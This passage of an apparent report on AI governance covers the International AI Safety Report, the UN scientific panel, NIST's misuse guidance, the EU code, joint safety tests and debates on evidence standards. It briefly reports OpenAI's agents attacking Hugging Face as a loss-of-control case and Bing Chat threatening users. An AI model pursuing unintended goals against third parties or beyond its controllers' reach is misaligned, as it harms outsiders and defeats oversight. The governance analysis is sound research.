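This is more informative than a compromise sentence that both sides could accept. But the summary doesn't show how many economists hold each view or which view has better evidence. The forecast for AI progress up to 2030 has a similar problem, because the writers consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue at the same rate or speed up dramatically, which covers nearly every possibility. In the main text, they add forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios to make the range more concrete.

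The panels' wording can also be hard to interpret. The AI report's summary contains the prediction that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", without giving a probability. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, but a reader of the AI report might take it to mean 55% or 90%.

#### Why it makes no recommendations

The writers leave recommendations, and the value judgements they involve, to policymakers. This also helps experts from countries with very different political systems work together, because they can agree on a test result more easily than on a law.

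At the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that the next step was up to policymakers.

However, readers can easily mistake a finding for a recommendation. The writers concluded that developers can make AI systems more robust by using several layers of safeguards, but IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* inaccurately reported that they had recommended doing so. The mistake is understandable, since most people who hear that something makes AI safer would assume that the speaker favors doing it.

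A government that wants to act on the finding about layers still has to judge whether another layer's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A second filter might stop a few more attacks but also block thousands of legitimate chemistry questions. The finding would still be true, but a government could reasonably decide not to require the filter.

#### The updates of autumn 2025

The International AI Safety Report's writers soon decided that one report a year was too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained why they were publishing a shorter "Key Update" in October 2025, nine months after the first edition. AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* quotes Bengio describing the update as a bridge to the next full report.

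In November, a second update in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* series covered technical safeguards and risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but it remained uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice. An inventory of practices would have recorded the growth but not this uncertainty.

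No similar update appears to have followed the February 2026 edition. The UN panel has since done more of the public work.

### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In February 2026, the assembly appointed 40 experts from 37 countries to three-year terms. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

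The panel's job is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military uses of AI, so the members left out autonomous weapons and any chemical or biological risks that belong to the military domain. These gaps come from the mandate that governments wrote, not from a scientific judgement about which risks matter.

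#### The preliminary report

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In between, they held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The date of the report mattered because governments were due to discuss AI at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, its next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

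The preliminary report has findings in seven domains:

- AI science and likely progress
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

This field is much wider than the "emerging risks" in Bengio's other report, and the members had about three months to cover it. They planned to consult outside experts more widely after publication, which helps to explain the word "preliminary" in the title.

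The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail. The report's nearly 400 references include journal articles, preprints, company documents and news stories. The members also list subjects on which they can't yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs and how easily people outside governments could use it to make biological weapons.

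The most relevant gap for anyone collecting best practices is the lack of evidence on whether governance works. The panel counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, including laws, voluntary commitments and technical standards. It found that these instruments rarely measure real-world effectiveness and that some measure only inputs. A company could satisfy an input measure by hiring ten safety staff, even if they prevented no harm.

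One passage on jobs shows the risk of working quickly. The panel cites American research that found a relative fall in employment of about 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. It also cites Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or pay. The members treat the difference as evidence that AI has different effects under different national institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, and the researchers may also have measured other things differently. Systematic reviewers would check whether the studies were comparable before attributing the difference to national institutions.

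#### The brief on the Hugging Face attack

The panel can also publish shorter "thematic briefs". It released the first on 21 September 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The panel issued it as an "advance unedited version" so that it would be ready while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, Bengio describes three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developer didn't intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. He says all three came together in the attack.

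The members distinguished what happened in the attack from what might happen with more capable agents. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat their uncertainty as proof that AI systems will stay controllable. The press release says that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", so people who read only the release may draw a stronger conclusion than the brief supports.

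Seven months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Some of the change is due to new evidence, but the definitions of loss of control also differed. In February the term meant that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In September it meant that people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI did stop its agents, so the attack doesn't meet the February definition. It is harder to rule out under the September one, because people may stop a system once without being able to do so reliably.

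#### The dispute over independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker and colleagues, who study AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, argued that the panel had claimed to be independent without showing that it was. They wanted to know how the panel was protected from industry and governments.

The critics' case is partly about money and personal interests. The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions, and it published no declarations of its members' interests. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a public database, and an IPCC committee reviews confidential ones. The critics stress that they have no evidence that donors or companies captured the panel.

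Critics also object to how the panel handled disagreement. The General Assembly asked it to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists, but readers can't tell from the phrase "broad consensus" whether 39 members accepted a finding or only 25. The critics want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain minority views and use defined terms for confidence, much as the IPCC does.

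The critics also complain that the panel relied on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" for its claims about AI progress, even though it warned that developers largely design the tests of their own models. One of the critics' examples is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. This example is weaker than it sounds, because the panel cites research by METR, a non-profit. The general complaint is still fair, since readers need to know how the panel adjusted for its sources' interests.

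The panel's report partly answers its critics, who go too far when they write that it doesn't address either kind of independence. The panel's members serve as UN "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The staff who helped draft the report answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administrative matters. The panel also states that it had full discretion over the report's content.

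But these protections deal mainly with instructions. A member could own shares in a developer, or depend on one for research funding, without breaking the promise. Publishing declarations of interest would address that problem with little effort. The critics disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. Their article's publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed that it has received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can take both facts into account when judging the critics' argument, though neither makes it wrong. They don't yet have the same kind of information about the panel's members.

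### Why two reports aren't two confirmations

Bengio's other report, the *International AI Safety Report*, reaches many of the same conclusions as the UN panel. Both, for example, describe an *evidence dilemma*, in which policymakers who wait for good evidence may act too late. A government might feel more confident in these conclusions because two international bodies agree on them.

But the two groups overlap. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Two of the UN panel's members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the 2026 safety report. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, is one of that report's credited authors.

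The UN panel also cites the safety report to support its claims that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill and that current governance is insufficient. On these points, it repeats an earlier group's conclusions, which is another case of circular support.

The second report, by the UN panel, covers harms that the first report set aside, and the panel includes members from countries with little influence over AI development, such as Burkina Faso and Uganda. Where the two reports agree, the agreement counts for more if the UN panel examined new evidence, which readers can find out only by following the references.

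### Two honest teams, two answers

A review's inclusion rules can change its conclusion even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two teams want to know what share of attacks AI filters stop. They search together and find the same 12 studies:

| Source | Studies | Age of the models | Average share of attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers by academics | 3 | Two years | 60% |
| Preprints by academics | 5 | One year | 75% |
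| Developers' own reports | 4 | New | 95% |

One review team accepts only peer-reviewed work and reports that filters stop 60% of attacks. Another accepts all studies, weights them equally and reports 78%. A minister who reads the first review may decide that filters are too weak to rely on, while one who reads the second may think they need only a little improvement.

Both teams can defend their rules. Peer reviewers catch errors, and a developer may publish only its best results. But peer review takes time, so the first team's answer may describe filters that companies no longer use.

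The table can't show who is closer to the truth about new filters. Filters may have improved from 60% to 95% in two years, or they may have barely improved and the developers may have tested theirs against easy attacks. The only reports on new models come from developers, so the table mixes the effect of newer technology with the effect of who ran the test. Even a single test of a new filter by outsiders would help separate the two effects, but another 20 developers' reports would not.

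The second team could make its review much more useful by showing all three averages instead of only the 78%. It could also repeat its calculation without the developers' reports, which gives 69%. Readers would then see that much of the favorable result depends on trusting the developers.

Developers' reports can also contain bad news that nobody else can discover. OpenAI had records of its agents' behaviour before and during the Hugging Face attack, which an academic could have studied only with the company's help. A panel that waited for peer-reviewed papers could hardly have published a useful brief ten weeks later. A strict rule on sources protects a review from companies' flattering claims, but it can also exclude the earliest warnings.

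For AI, it is usually better to admit preprints and company documents, mark them clearly and show how the findings change without them. The asterisks in the safety report are a first step towards marking these sources, but neither they nor the UN panel's long reference list shows how the conclusions would change without company evidence.

### Whether governments should approve the findings

The IPCC and the two AI bodies differ most in the power they give to governments:

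| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints people? | Governments and other organisations nominate authors, and an elected scientific bureau selects them | The UK commissioned the report; 29 countries and three organisations nominated advisers | The General Assembly appoints the 40 members |
| Who approves the text? | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and the writers | The panel, by "broad consensus" |
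| What evidence do they admit? | Mostly peer-reviewed research, with other sources if the authors can vouch for them | Papers, preprints and company documents, with a mark for industry sources | Papers, preprints, company documents and news reports |
| How do they state confidence? | Five defined levels, and words with set probabilities | Descriptions of the evidence, competing views and gaps | Descriptions of the evidence and a list of gaps |
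| How often do they report? | A major assessment every five to seven years, with special reports in between | About once a year, with two shorter updates in 2025 | Once a year, with briefs when needed |

Line-by-line approval makes a report harder to ignore. A government that has accepted a sentence in public can't easily call it biased in the next round of negotiations. Officials who have argued over the text for days also understand it better than those who receive it by email. Governments don't approve the AI reports line by line, so a government that dislikes a finding can point out that it never agreed to it.

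The first drawback is delay. The safety report team found even a yearly schedule too slow, and the UN panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months. If approval had added six months to the brief on the Hugging Face attack, governments would have received it in March 2027, when developers might have been training very different agents.

When governments approve a report, they can also remove information they find inconvenient. In Berlin in 2014, an IPCC summary on cutting emissions lost several charts after some governments objected to how the charts grouped countries by income. The material stayed in the longer documents, which far fewer people read. Government approval might also have removed points from the UN panel's report, such as its finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters and its warning that concentrated AI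 power could enable "authoritarian capture".

Even when governments have no role in approving a report, its authors may soften a sentence in advance to avoid a dispute or keep colleagues on board. The IPCC's arguments take place in front of many governments and observers, but there is no public record of a compromise among the 40 UN experts unless the panel publishes one. The Umeå researchers' request for records of disagreement therefore matters even if no government interfered.

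Governments could get some of the benefits of approving a report without having a veto over its findings. They could agree in advance on the questions and the rules for evidence, and leave the answers to the experts. They could then have a fixed period, such as 30 days, to publish written objections beside the findings they dispute. A government that disagreed with the experts about a safeguard it favours would have to explain why, and the experts could reply.

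This would suit reviews of frontier AI better than line-by-line approval does, because an agreed summary of last year's models is of limited use to an official dealing with this year's. Line-by-line approval is slower and makes more sense for the rare document that has to support a treaty. If countries were going to accept inspections of their developers, for example, it would be worth spending a week to agree on the sentence that explains why the inspections are needed.

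## Writing technical guidance: drafts, public comment and joint tests

Evidence reviews can point out the weaknesses of pre-release tests, and *technical guidance* advises developers on which tests to run, who should run them and what to do with the results. Agencies rarely know enough to write this guidance alone, because the companies that will use it have much of the practical knowledge. So agencies publish drafts for comment, bring in outside experts to write the text, or try out methods with other governments.

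### How NIST revised its guidance on misuse

The US standards institute, NIST, has published two drafts of a guide numbered AI 800-1. The first, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, came out in July 2024. *Dual-use* models are general-purpose models that people could also use to cause serious harm, for example by attacking computer networks.

NIST sets seven objectives for developers: describing possible threats, planning safeguards, protecting the model from theft, measuring what it can do, deciding whether to release it, watching for misuse, and publishing an account of the work. For example, a developer planning a model that might help criminals break into hospital computers would first describe who might attack, which tasks the model could do for them and how much harm would follow. NIST calls this description a *threat profile*. Under each objective, NIST lists practices,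 advice on carrying them out, and documents that would show that the developer had done so.

According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented. NIST published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on 15 January 2025. It added long appendices on testing methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks, along with advice for cloud providers and app stores. It also put more weight on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond the tools attackers already have.

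Some of the smaller edits matter more to a developer:

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the document contains | "Best practices" | "Procedures" and a framework |
| Planning for misuse (Practice 2.1) | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to safeguards and other measures |
| Options if the risk of release is too high (Practice 5.3) | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay the release |
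| Who should do the red teaming | Outside experts who are independent of the developer | A team chosen for its ability, with independence as one factor |

Most of these edits give developers more freedom, but in the second draft NIST still advises them to adjust or halt development if they can't manage the risk of someone stealing a dangerous model. The new appendices also give developers far more detail.

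The first row shows NIST becoming more careful about the word "best". In the new introduction, it no longer claims to identify best practices, and it adds elsewhere that best practices for evaluating models "remain in flux". But NIST's announcement of the same draft still called the contents "voluntary best practices".

#### The change to Practice 2.1

Under the first version of Practice 2.1, a developer had to identify a level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable. For example, it might have decided to accept no more than a 1% chance per year of criminals using its model to shut down a hospital. It would then have needed to estimate that chance.

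Under the second version, the developer starts from what the model may be able to do. If it expects the model to find unknown flaws in hospital software, it might plan to check users' identities and block certain requests. It should also explain why those measures are adequate.

Schuett, Williams and three colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had asked for a change in this direction in a submission with the same title as the draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They argued that risk estimates were still too unreliable to decide whether a developer should release a model, and that developers could evaluate capabilities more reliably. They still saw a use for risk thresholds in deciding where to set capability thresholds, because harm is what people ultimately care about.

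NIST did only part of what Schuett and colleagues wanted. They had proposed that a developer release a model only if it stayed below a capability threshold or the developer had put adequate safeguards in place. The new Practice 2.1 links capabilities to safeguards but doesn't mention thresholds of any kind. The only document NIST had suggested for the old practice was a statement of the risks the developer considered unacceptable, and the new practice doesn't require one. The revision avoids a number that nobody could estimate well, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to show that a developer has broken its own rule.

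It isn't certain that the GovAI submission caused the change, because NIST thanked its commenters as a group and didn't say who had asked for what. The submission matches some other edits more closely. For example, the researchers suggested mentioning physical security as well as cybersecurity, and NIST did so in the second draft. But with more than 70 commenters, someone else may have made the same suggestion.

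Other groups with different aims also saw their advice in the new text. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI models, announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy welcomed several changes in line with its earlier feedback. The SIIA, a trade association for software companies, had asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where developers lacked technical guidance on how to follow them. NIST didn't add the label, but it noted in a new footnote that the state of the science might make some objectives hard to achieve fully.

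A US agency generally has to consider the comments it receives and explain its decision when it makes a binding rule, but not when it issues voluntary guidance. NIST could still publish a table of the main suggestions with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each, so readers wouldn't have to guess at those reasons by comparing drafts.

#### A draft without a final version

Five days after NIST released the second draft, President Trump took office and revoked the executive order that had led to the guide. NIST kept the comment period open until 15 March 2025. An update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guide as still active in August 2025, but NIST does not appear to have published a final version. NIST's AI centre has since turned to guidance on evaluation, including the November 2026 draft on measuring uplift.

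Developers can still use the drafts. But anyone who cites AI 800-1 should give the draft's date, because a company that promises to follow "the NIST guidance" might mean either version of Practice 2.1.

### How outside experts wrote the EU code

NIST's staff wrote their own drafts. The EU AI Office instead had 13 independent experts write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The experts chaired or vice-chaired four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with severe risks from the most capable models, covering how to assess them, how to reduce them by technical means and how a company should organise itself to manage them.

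About 1,000 participants joined the process, which opened in September 2024. They included developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March. After each draft, participants sent written comments and attended meetings, and the chairs decided what to change. The final text was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July.

Successive drafts let participants object to changes before the code was final. In the first draft, the chairs put large-scale discrimination on the main list of severe risks that developers would have to assess. By the third draft, they had moved it to a second list of risks for developers to consider, and civil society groups protested. The final code still left it off the list of risks that every signatory with a highly capable model must assess. That list has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological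 and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

Developers had more ways to take part than most participants, because the chairs held separate workshops with the companies whose models the code would cover. The chairs had good reason to do this, since only those companies knew how long a proposed test would take their staff. But other participants couldn't challenge what the companies said there. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the developers had privileged access. An agency that holds such meetings can reduce this problem by publishing what each company asked for.

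The chairs' independence protected the text from direct control by any company, but not from assumptions shared across a small field. Yoshua Bengio, who leads both international evidence reviews, chaired the group on technical measures. Markus Anderljung, one of the GovAI researchers who had commented on NIST's draft, was a vice-chair of the group on company governance. Marta Ziosi, who later compared developers' safety frameworks with risk management standards, was a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment. They were well qualified, but agreement between the EU code and NIST's guidance, like agreement between the two evidence reviews, isn't fully independent.

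### Running one test in several countries

Public comment works well for finding unclear wording or unreasonable costs. It is less useful for finding out whether a test gives the same result when somebody else runs it, which governments have to check by running the test.

The international network of government AI institutes began joint tests in November 2024 with a pilot on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Developers do much of their safety work in English, so the next exercise, which Singapore's institute led in 2025, tested whether safeguards also held in other languages.

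The teams tested two models whose weights anyone could download. They used ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, and more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. An AI model judged each answer, and speakers of the language also reviewed answers so that the teams could compare the AI and human judgments.

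The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, so a developer that tests only in English may overestimate how safe its model is in other languages. The teams also found that some prompts needed changes for the local culture as well as a translation. For instance, a question about fraud involving American social security numbers wouldn't be a realistic test in Kenya, so the translator should substitute a local equivalent. A literal translation could make the model look safer or less safe than it is because the question no longer makes sense.

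The AI judge was also more reliable in some conditions than in others. If a model says "I can't help with that" and then explains how to commit the crime anyway, the judge might count the answer as a refusal. If it makes this mistake more often in Telugu than in French, the institutes will report a difference between the languages that comes from the judge, not the model. The teams concluded that testers should look for cases where their instructions to an AI judge fail before relying on it, and that human reviewers need clearer rules on what counts as a harmful answer.

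A single institute would have struggled to find these problems, because few have staff who can judge answers in ten languages. The network's third exercise applied the same approach to AI agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The teams again focused more on method than on ranking the models.

If ten institutes run the same test in the same way and get the same score, the test is *reliable*, meaning that it gives consistent results. But it is *valid* only if it measures what the institutes care about, and their agreement doesn't show that. Ten bathroom scales that all read five kilos too low would also agree with each other. To find out whether a safety test is valid, researchers need to compare its results with something outside the test, such as how often people misuse the model after its release.

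### Whether developers control guidance through what they know

In each of these processes, the agency depends on information from companies its guidance would affect. *Regulatory capture* occurs when regulated companies shape rules for their own benefit. The law professor Wendy Wagner described one form, *information capture*, in which companies gain an advantage by submitting so much complicated technical material that officials and other commenters can't keep up.

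AI seems vulnerable to both, because developers know more about their models than anyone else does. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of information capture in comments to US agencies. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, their comments should contain more of it than other commenters' do.

#### How the researchers counted evidence

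Tran and colleagues, at the University of Washington, searched federal records for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model". They got 208 results and kept 40 *dockets*, the public files for proposed rules or requests for information. Each was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or a guidance document. The 40 dockets came from ten agencies.

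The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns and extra documents attached to comments, which left 2,664 comments.

They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find every sentence that cited a source and match it to its link, footnote or reference. To check the model, they marked up 101 comments by hand. About 82% of the citing sentences the model picked out were correct, and it found about 90% of those they had marked. It did slightly worse on links and footnotes. These errors would distort a comparison between groups only if the model missed more citations from one group than another.

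Next, the researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They classified most of them with simple rules, such as checking for a ".gov" address. A second model searched the web to classify the rest, and people classified the cases where it wasn't confident. The researchers checked 623 of the model's confident answers and found three mistakes.

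Longer comments cite more sources, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how many citations each group would include in a comment of the same length. They also accounted for differences in citation counts between organisations and between dockets.

#### What they found

A business would supply about four citations in a comment of typical length, and a university nearly ten:

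| Commenter | Expected citations at typical length | All citations, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business | Legal sources, relative to business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 2.40 | about 8 | 1.19 (unclear) |
| Civil society group | 9.3 | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.20 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.15 | 5.57 | 2.84 (unclear) |
| Trade association | 6.7 | 1.67 | 1.13 (unclear) | 3.33 |
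| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

"Unclear" means that the 95% interval includes 1, so the group may not differ from businesses. For example, the interval for government bodies' citations of legal sources is 0.94 to 8.55. The researchers say in their summary that universities, governments and civil society groups all cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses. Their detailed results support this for research, but for legal sources only in the case of civil society groups.

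Trade associations usually speak for companies, and they cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. A company can write a short comment with few references and leave the legal argument to its association, so counting their comments separately makes industry as a whole look less prepared than it is.

Every type of commenter cited preprints, which made up 41.9% of citations to research articles (1,867 of 4,451). The share ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society groups, but the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for comment length and repeat comments by the same organisation. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Many of the others were recent and may still appear in one.

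Businesses weren't unusual in citing their own work either, since slightly more than half of the 779 commenters studied did so at least once. But 38 commenters made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 55%. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so agencies would do better to watch for particular organisations than to distrust a whole sector.

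When the researchers looked only at research articles, universities cited their own work most, in 40% of cases, compared with about 16% for businesses. However, 64% of the businesses' self-citations were to preprints, compared with 38% for universities. An official who relies on a company's comment may therefore be reading the company's own research before any journal has reviewed it. This comparison rests on only 117 business self-citations, and the researchers present it as a subject for further study.

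#### What the study can't rule out

These results are evidence against the idea that companies get their way by overwhelming agencies with references. Tran and colleagues found little support for treating public comments alone as a means of information capture.

The researchers go further and use the political scientist Roger Pielke's terms to describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options before a decision-maker, and businesses as "issue advocates", who argue for one option. But they didn't record which options each comment supported. Citations don't show this, because a campaign group can cite 20 papers that all support the same conclusion, and a business can describe three workable options without citing anything.

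Few citations may even be a sign of power. Suppose a developer writes, "In our experience, two weeks of red teaming is enough for a model of this kind." This cites nothing, so it would count as no evidence, but officials might give it great weight because nobody outside the company has comparable experience. An academic who disagreed would have to cite several papers and might still be less convincing.

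The study counts citations, so it also can't measure what developers leave out. A company that knows its filters fail against a new kind of attack doesn't have to mention this in a public comment. Its advantage then comes from withholding information, not from submitting too much of it.

The method may also understate how informative businesses are, for three reasons. The researchers excluded attached reports. They classified anything on an ordinary website as a website, even a detailed technical report about a model. And the "business" group includes every company that commented, only a small share of which are frontier developers.

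The researchers measured what people submitted, not whether it changed the text. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. They also cite earlier research that found businesses had more influence than others on final rules. Companies can also use lobbying, private meetings and testimony to Congress.

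So the claim that developers control guidance through what they know remains unproven. The study weakens one version, in which companies dominate the public record. To test the other versions, researchers would need to compare successive drafts with the submissions, as with Practice 2.1, and learn what companies told officials privately. An agency could make this easier by asking a developer for the data behind any claim about its own experience, and by saying in the guidance when the developer didn't provide them.

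### When an evaluation passes for a standard

Companies can also influence guidance by supplying the tests it relies on. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that AI evaluations borrow the authority of technical standards without the deliberation that gives standards their authority.

People trust standards partly because experts write them and partly because the experts follow a set procedure. ISO, for example, has rules for voting, balancing the interests on a committee and handling objections. Once the members have agreed on a standard, such as a limit on how hot a kettle's handle may get, a laboratory can test whether a product meets it.

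Abdu and Jacobs think that AI developers and governments often skip the first step. A company might write its own test of whether a chatbot is safe for children and announce a score of 98%. The score looks like a laboratory measurement, but no committee of parents, teachers and child protection specialists has agreed on what the test should include or whether 98% is good enough. The company can also choose whichever of the many competing tests suits its model.

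This shifts authority towards the people who can build tests. According to Abdu and Jacobs, a company that publishes evaluations on child safety, bias and elections begins to look like an expert on all three, although its staff may know mainly about AI. Deciding whose safety matters, and how much, then looks like a technical detail.

The paper's evidence is mostly statements by companies and agencies about evaluation. It shows that the comparison with standards is common, but not that the comparison has led any official to a worse decision. Some of the paper's interpretations are also disputable. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the US Senate that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed funding so that testing and auditing would be effective. The paper presents this as an argument for delaying regulation. But Amodei was right that the tests were immature,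 and someone who wanted strict regulation could say the same thing.

The argument only partly fits NIST's guidance. NIST asked the public for comments, which is more deliberation than most evaluations get. But the second draft of AI 800-1 gives pages of advice on how to measure misuse risk and leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the joint tests, the institutes likewise compared ways of measuring harmful answers but didn't decide how many would be too many.

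Abdu and Jacobs don't think turning evaluations into formal standards would solve the problem, because powerful companies have shaped standards too. They want governments to agree on meaningful standards before choosing evaluations, and to make sure the public interest is represented in both.

That order is hard to follow when nobody yet knows what testers can measure. A committee that limited how much a model may help a novice make a weapon, before anyone could measure such help, would be guessing. Governments could instead alternate between developing measures and setting limits. Testers could develop a rough measure, and a wider group, including people whom the model might harm, could then decide what result would be unacceptable. If the group decided this before the next model was tested, the model's developer couldn't adjust the limit to fit the result.

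## How much evidence a recommendation needs

Testers may need years to develop a reliable measure of a danger, and governments often have to decide what to recommend before then. A government that acts early may recommend a practice that is ineffective or unnecessary. One that waits for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or AI capabilities may advance so suddenly that it can no longer prevent the harm. The International AI Safety Report calls this problem the *evidence dilemma*.

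The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the dilemma central to its July 2026 report. The panel warns that governments need science to make good decisions about AI, but may get clear answers only when they can no longer use them. In this version of the dilemma, the panel stresses the danger of waiting and says little about the danger of acting too early. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further, saying that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urging leaders to act without delay (United Nations, 2026). The dilemma alone doesn't support that recommendation, because a government that acts quickly can also act badly.

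In the full report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists ways to get evidence sooner. Researchers can build tests from realistic tasks, look inside models for signs of dishonesty, and track what models do after release. These methods take time and money, so governments still have to decide what to do before the results arrive.

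### The case for strong evidence first

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide whether to sign SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. That month, seventeen academics argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. Newsom vetoed the bill a few days later and gave a similar reason.

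The academics warned that legislators who don't clearly understand a risk may pass a law that does more harm than good. For example, a law that required three months of testing for knowledge of biological weapons would delay every new model, including those that help doctors, and would prevent no harm if the tests measured the wrong thing.

Like NIST in its second draft, they wanted researchers to focus on marginal risk. If a search engine already gives people the same instructions for making a poison as an AI model does, restricting the model will have drawbacks and stop few poisoners.

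Mistaken rules can also last a long time. After the veto, California published a report that Newsom had requested, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It uses the early internet as an example of how first choices persist even when new risks appear. A bad AI rule could persist in the same way once companies had hired staff and designed products around it. The lack of a rule could persist too, which is why the report also calls for developers to build in safety early.

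The 2024 group called for more research, more openness from developers and an early warning system for dangerous capabilities, and suggested that a register of capable models might help. But they wanted researchers to study how much disclosure was worth the burden on developers. They also found no solid evidence for the computing power thresholds that the US and the EU used to decide which models their rules covered.

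The article doesn't define "highly committal", so a government could agree with the article and still not know whether its own proposal needs strong evidence. A ban on a type of model is clearly highly committal and a two-page incident form clearly isn't, but compulsory outside testing could be classed either way.

### The case for rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding a high standard of evidence can stop governments from ever getting that evidence. It says that existing research is biased, that waiting won't correct the bias, and that the first rules should therefore make developers produce better information.

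#### Bias in the existing evidence

Developers choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers learned little. The UN panel notes that government experts also mainly receive the safety-test data that developers choose to share, apart from some disclosures that laws require.

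Researchers also study what they can easily measure. They can quickly find out whether a model makes openly hostile statements about an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop. It is harder to detect whether the model still describes members of that group in subtly different words. Casper and colleagues also cite a review which found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability, so a model could look safer simply because it was more capable.

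A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded on the tenth, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. A government that counted only observed harms would have considered the shuttle safe the day before the disaster.

Industry money is another source of bias. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. According to a study that Casper and colleagues cite, most academic computer scientists have worked for a large technology company or received money from one. The researchers compare this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research.

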